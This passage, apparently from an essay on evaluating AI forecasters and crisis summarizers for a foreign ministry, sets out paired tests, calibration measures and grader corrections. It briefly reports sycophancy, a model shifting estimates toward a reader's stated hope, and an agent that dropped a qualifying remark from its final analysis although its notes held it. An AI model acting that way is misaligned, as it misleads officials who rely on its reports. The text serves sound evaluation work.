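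Good calibration is not enough either. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues tested four AI agents on questions about late 2025, roughly a tenth of them on international security and diplomacy. Grok 4.20 was the best calibrated (reliability 0.003) but had the worst Brier score (0.165) because its resolution was only 0.039. They compare it to a meteorologist who forecasts London's average chance of rain every day without looking at a radar. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less well calibrated (0.005) but had a higher resolution (0.073) and the best Brier score (0.131).

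A signed bias of +0.30 from ten events is also weak evidence. If each truce had an independent 60% chance of happening, three or fewer of the ten would still happen about 5% of the time.

Hedging can also be mistaken for optimism. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, report that models pull their forecasts toward 50%, so that an event with a true chance of 85% might get 60%. By the same pattern, an event with a 15% chance might get 40%. If peace deals are rare, a model that hedges this way will overestimate them and look optimistic, but it will overestimate rare invasions just as badly.

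A tester should therefore score hoped-for and feared events with similar base rates and subtract one signed bias from the other. In this example the result is 25 − 25 = 0, so the model is inaccurate on rare events but not slanted toward hope. Calculating both biases requires real outcomes, which the Skew measure lacked.

### Three paired tests

Signed bias can show that forecasts were too hopeful but not why. To find the cause, a tester can run a model twice on the same question, changing one thing between runs, and compare the two probabilities. These paired tests don't need outcomes, so they work on an ongoing war.

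| What the tester changes | What a sound model's estimate does | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's stated hope | Stays the same | Sycophancy |
| The number of copies of one report | Stays the same | Double counting |
| The dominant source, by removing it or attributing its words to someone else | Moves by as much as the change in evidence is worth | Too much or too little weight on the source |

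The first test uses two prompts that are identical except that one includes "I badly want these talks to succeed" and the other "I badly want these talks to fail". Each prompt goes into a fresh conversation. The model may give the same numerical estimate both times but word one summary more optimistically, so someone who doesn't know which prompt produced which summary should rate the wording too.

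The second test compares the model's estimate from a file with one copy of the mediator's remark to its estimate from a file with eight. The length of the file might itself change the answer, so the file with one copy needs filler, such as reports on an unrelated subject, to match the other's length. The tester should then repeat the test with a discouraging report. If hopeful copies raise the estimate and discouraging copies lower it by a similar amount, the model is double counting. If only the hopeful copies have an effect, the model itself may lean toward optimism.

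The third test removes the dominant source, which, unlike the changes in the first two tests, should usually shift the model's estimate. In the earlier invented example, the mediator's statement raised the chance of a ceasefire from 30% to 39%, so removing every version of it should lower the estimate by about nine points. If the estimate falls from 70% to 30%, the model gave the statement far too much weight. Before seeing the model's answers, analysts must judge how much the source should change the estimate. If they disagree, the tester should use a range.

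A variant of the third test keeps the words but changes the speaker, to check whether the model's estimate depends on the speaker's motives. The estimate should rise if the tester attributes "some progress" to a monitor who attended the talks and has nothing to gain from optimism, but stay about the same if the tester attributes it to a second mediator with the same incentives as the first.

The number of pairs needed for the first two tests depends on how much the answers vary:

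$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the paired differences and *δ* is the smallest average shift worth detecting. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size. To detect 3 points when the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, a tester needs (2.8 × 10 / 3)², or about 88 pairs. A 5-point shift would take 32 pairs and a 1-point shift nearly 800.

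A standard deviation of 10 points for the difference between paired runs is realistic. When Liptay and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 hard questions, they found an average standard deviation of 8 points between runs on the same question. The difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, which would raise the number of pairs needed from 88 to about 112. Averaging several runs of each version would reduce that number.

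The pairs should come from many crises, since 88 questions about one file would show only how the model handles that file. If 88 pairs show an average shift of zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +2 points, so the tester can rule out a large average effect. The model could still shift up in some crises and down in others, which a plot of the individual differences would show.

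### Models against expert forecasters

On general forecasting questions, the best AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

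Geopolitics was one of 17 subjects in the spring 2026 tournament, but Metaculus did not score it separately. Bots and professionals had only 99 questions in common, so a separate score would have meant little.

ForecastBench results are similar. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate, and it planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

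Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasters had worked largely alone, although teams do better, and that few of the questions resembled the novel geopolitical problems its clients bring. One question was whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but its complaint about the questions is relevant to a ministry, whose officials are more likely to ask about geopolitics than sport.

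Good Judgment also suspected that some systems were copying the prediction-market prices that ForecastBench includes in its prompts. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the prices they had received. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

ForecastBench's baseline models also answered identical questions with and without the market price, which is a large example of the source-removal test. On a scale where a constant answer of 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100, these models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Many questions a ministry cares about, such as whether one delegation will accept a withdrawal line, have no market price to copy. But the baseline models have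 fewer tools than the leading entries, so the best systems might lose less accuracy without the price.

There are fewer results from actual conflicts, and they are worse. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) found that on the world's least-covered conflict zones, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters performed exactly like a forecaster who answers "yes" to every question. It predicted every event that happened, but only 25% of its "yes" answers were right. A simple statistical model that wasn't given the country's name had a similar overall score with fewer false alarms. Llama is well behind current models, but a ministry that follows a war that gets little coverage should still test its model on that war, because results from Ukraine or Gaza may not apply to it.

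The label "politics" can mislead for the same reason. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found that OpenAI's o3 did better on politics than on economics, but the political questions included one about the date of a debate between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump.

Liptay and colleagues had human experts examine 130 of Opus 4.6's weakest forecasts, 24 of which turned out to contain serious errors of strategic reasoning. The errors about the world mostly involved leaders' incentives, or whether leaders would do what they had announced. Judging a mediator's optimism or a general's threat takes the same skill. Opus also forecast less accurately from research summaries gathered by someone else than from its own searches (Brier scores of 0.153 and 0.131). Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well both ways, so the gap may depend on the model as well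 as the summaries.

Intelligence analysts are a closer comparison for a ministry than tournament players, but agencies have rarely let anyone score them. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared the probabilities in 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The forecasts were well calibrated and had good resolution. Their main fault was underconfidence, which was greater for harder forecasts and for those that mattered more to policy.

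Analysts can be underconfident without being pessimistic. For example, they might give a 70% chance to truces that happen 85% of the time, and a 30% chance to truces that happen 15% of the time. Both forecasts are too close to 50%, but if the analysts make equal numbers of each, the errors cancel and their signed bias is zero. To find out whether Canadian analysts were hopeful, someone would have to mark which outcomes their readers wanted.

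The American intelligence agencies' research arm instead ran a forecasting tournament called ACE. It had more than 9,000 participants and 600 questions, according to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026). A tournament has precise questions from the start, but it tests people who choose to take part rather than analysts writing for a minister.

Another public record is the series of regular updates on the war in Ukraine from Britain's Defence Intelligence, which use the official likelihood terms. Researchers could convert those terms to probability ranges, mark the outcomes Britain hoped for, and calculate a signed bias. They could then ask a model the same questions, giving it only the news from the same days. Many of the updates explain what has already happened, so only some would yield forecasts.

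### Why wars are hard to score

Testing a model on past wars is faster than waiting for new ones, but the model may know how they ended. Liptay and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 4.7 because its training extended past the events in their questions. Telling the model to forget the outcome doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues' study of the Iran war cites research in which models told to "pretend not to know" an outcome did not reliably act as if they didn't know it.

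Search results can also leak answers. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, leaks affected 1.65% of the search results in one back-test of the AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. If leaks were spread evenly, an agent that read 50 results would have a 56% chance of seeing at least one. They probably cluster on a few questions, so they spoil some forecasts and leave most unaffected. Liptay and colleagues avoided live searches by saving about 10,000 web pages for each question when they first asked it. A ministry can do better still by logging forecasts about current events before anyone knows the answer.

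Vague questions can undermine a test without anyone noticing, because the answers can always seem correct. A commentator in The Cipher Brief suggests giving an AI the same reporting as an analyst and comparing their estimates. ChatGPT put the likelihood of a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine at 30–50%. The estimate had no deadline or definition of a deal, so no outcome could prove it wrong. PHIA warns analysts against similar wording, such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen".

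A tester could score a question such as "Will both governments announce a halt to all ground fighting by 31 January, and will it last at least seven days?" The question should also name the source that settles disputes and stay open until the deadline, since the early cut-off in the Iran study made forecasts of no ceasefire look correct. Dropping questions that are hard to settle can also slant the results, because failed talks often end in confusion and are harder to score than talks that end in a signed document.

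The shortage of wars is harder to fix. Forecasts about the same war tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than their number suggests. If a tester has 20 questions on each of ten wars, and outcomes within a war have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 questions are worth about as much as 42 independent ones. Adding 200 more questions about the same ten wars would help very little. Questions about smaller events in many conflicts, such as prisoner exchanges and aid convoys, would help more, although a model could forecast convoys accurately and still overestimate the chance of peace.

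Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a model gives a truce a 70% chance of collapsing, and the minister sends an envoy who saves it, the forecast will be scored as too alarmist. A hopeful forecast can let a truce collapse by persuading the minister that no envoy is needed. Alur and colleagues mention this problem, which researchers call performative prediction.

A tester could keep some forecasts sealed until the outcome is known, but withholding a good warning could lead to deaths. A more acceptable method is to score only forecasts about things the ministry can't influence, and to record what the ministry did about the others. The model can also give two estimates, one assuming that the ministry acts and one assuming that it doesn't, though the tester can check only the one whose assumption turns out to be true.

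### Checking claims that never resolve

Much of a crisis summary is about the present, such as who holds a town or whether a delegation is negotiating in good faith. PHIA's yardstick covers these judgements as well as forecasts. Satellite images or captured documents may later settle a few of them, but most will never have an agreed answer, so they can't be given a Brier score. A reviewer can still check each claim in the summary against the source file, using the official standards as a guide to what to look for.

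1. **Coverage.** Before reading the summary, the reviewer lists the most important facts in the file, grouped by independent source. The reviewer then checks which of them the summary includes and whether it keeps their force. "Differences remain" would not count as including a refusal to discuss withdrawal.
2. **Attribution.** For each claim, the reviewer checks that the summary names the speaker and keeps the speaker's hedges and limits. ODNI requires analysts to separate reported information from their own assumptions and judgements, and to describe a source's access, motivation and possible bias.
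3. **Omitted dissent.** For each main judgement, the reviewer finds the strongest report against it and looks for that report in the summary. PHIA tells analysts to include contradictory information that significantly affects a judgement, and ODNI wants significant disagreements between agencies brought to readers' attention.

If the model keeps working notes, the reviewer should read them too. Liptay and colleagues describe an Opus 4.6 agent forecasting whether Nigerian university lecturers would hold a nationwide strike. The union's president had said the next phase would be "total", but also that the union would meet again before deciding. The agent recorded the second remark in its notes but left it out of its final analysis. It put the chance of a strike at 72%, and no qualifying strike took place. A reviewer who read only the final analysis would not have known that the agent had seen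 the second remark.

ODNI also expects daily crisis reports to note any change in their judgements. A model that starts afresh each morning may do this badly, because its estimate can move by several points even when the evidence hasn't changed. A reviewer can check for this by rerunning yesterday's file alongside today's. If the two estimates differ no more than repeated runs of the same file do, the summary shouldn't report a change.

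The results of these checks should keep their plus or minus sign, just as forecast errors should. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), on violence in West Africa, does this by taking the rate at which a language model labels battles as attacks on civilians and subtracting the rate at which it labels attacks on civilians as battles. The result is positive if the model's errors tend to make the armed group look worse, and negative if they tend to make it look better.

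A reviewer can treat omissions the same way. Suppose a file contains ten hopeful facts and ten discouraging ones of similar importance, and the summary leaves out two of the hopeful facts and six of the discouraging ones. The omission rates are 20% and 60%, so the summary has a hopeful slant of 40 percentage points. Deciding which facts are similarly important takes judgement, so two reviewers should sort them separately, ideally without knowing which model wrote the summary.

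This work is slow, so a ministry will want a language model to do it, but model graders make errors of their own. Liptay and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rank ten features of good forecasting by how prominent they were in each agent's reasoning. Human experts then removed two of the ten from the main comparison because differences in how the agents laid out their answers had made the comparison unrealistic. Graders can also disagree, as Gemini and DeepSeek did over the BBC's war coverage. A grader that reads "possible" as 51% may also approve a summary that changes an analyst's "possible" to "an even chance".

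A grader that shares the summarizer's slant would cause the most trouble. A summary that leaves out 40% of the hopeful facts and 40% of the discouraging ones has no slant. But if the grader detects 90% of the missing hopeful facts and only 70% of the missing discouraging ones, it will report omission rates of 36% and 28%. This error makes the balanced summary look gloomy and would make a slightly hopeful one look balanced.

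A tester can measure how often a grader catches each kind of omission by planting errors. People first write summaries they agree are fair, then delete a hopeful fact from some and an equally important discouraging fact from others. The share of each kind that the grader catches is its detection rate, and dividing the omission rates it reports by these detection rates corrects them. For example, if the grader reports one kind of omission in 28% of summaries and the other in 36%, and its detection rates are 70% and 90%, the corrected rate is 40% for both. The correction assumes that the grader raises no false alarms, so the test set should also include fair summaries with nothing missing.
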